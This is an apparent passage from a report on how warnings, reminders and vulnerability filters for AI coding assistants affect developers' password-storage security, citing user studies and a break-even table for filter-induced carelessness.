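*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) is the closest test of a warning. In the study, 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest the outdated MD5 algorithm. The study tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines.

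All three measures improved security awareness, but 32% of the people warned about an insecure recommendation still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure and often said they were confident in it. Measuring how much the warnings helped would also require knowing how many people would have accepted the same code without one.

It does show why a detector's recall is a poor measure of its effect. If developers ignored DeepDevVuln's correct warnings at the same rate, its 90% recall would mean a reduction of at most 61%. The true figure could be quite different, because an editor produces many more warnings than a single experimental task, and many of them are wrong.

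False alarms make warnings easier to ignore. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), a study cited by Biolo and colleagues, 17 professional developers used an AI vulnerability detector in their editors. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems.

Developers who take a warning seriously still have to fix the flaw. In a pilot study by Biolo and colleagues, eight doctoral students tried to repair vulnerable Python programs, with up to 20 minutes for each. The students knew that each program had a vulnerability but not what or where it was. Their repairs passed all the security tests in 8 of 16 attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 16 without it. The sample is tiny, and an alert that identifies the line would make the job easier, but a correct warning does not guarantee that a developer will fix the flaw.

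Reminding developers about security before they start seems to help. Yardim and colleagues randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups and told two of the groups to store passwords securely. That instruction significantly improved their code, and it worked just as well when the researchers also told people to use an AI assistant. However, a reminder at the start of one task is different from a stream of alerts over months.

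### Whether a filter makes developers less careful

A filter that silently withholds suggestions gives developers nothing to respond to, but it could still make them check the remaining suggestions less carefully, either because they know about the filter or because they encounter fewer flaws. No study appears to have tested this.

A calculation shows how much it could matter. The share of displayed suggestions that are insecure, multiplied by the fraction of those that the developer fails to catch (the miss rate), gives the share that are insecure and get past the developer. In the table, 36% of suggestions are insecure before filtering, as in earlier examples. The stronger filter has DeepDevVuln's offline error rates, and the weaker one has those of audit pressure, the best single method in Rahman and colleagues' tests on working AI-generated programs. The last two columns give the miss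 rate at which carelessness would cancel the filter's benefit.

| Filter | Insecure share displayed | Break-even if developers missed 32% before | Break-even if developers missed 80% before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger | 18% | 64% | Impossible |
| Weaker | 30% | 38% | 96% |

The 32% comes from developers who had received a notice, so developers without one might well miss more. The 80% is a hypothetical figure for developers who check very little.

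If developers already miss most insecure suggestions, a filter that halves the number of such suggestions will help even if developers stop checking altogether. But if careful developers use a weak filter, a rise in their miss rate from 32% to 38% would cancel its benefit. An experiment would need several hundred developers to detect a change that small reliably.
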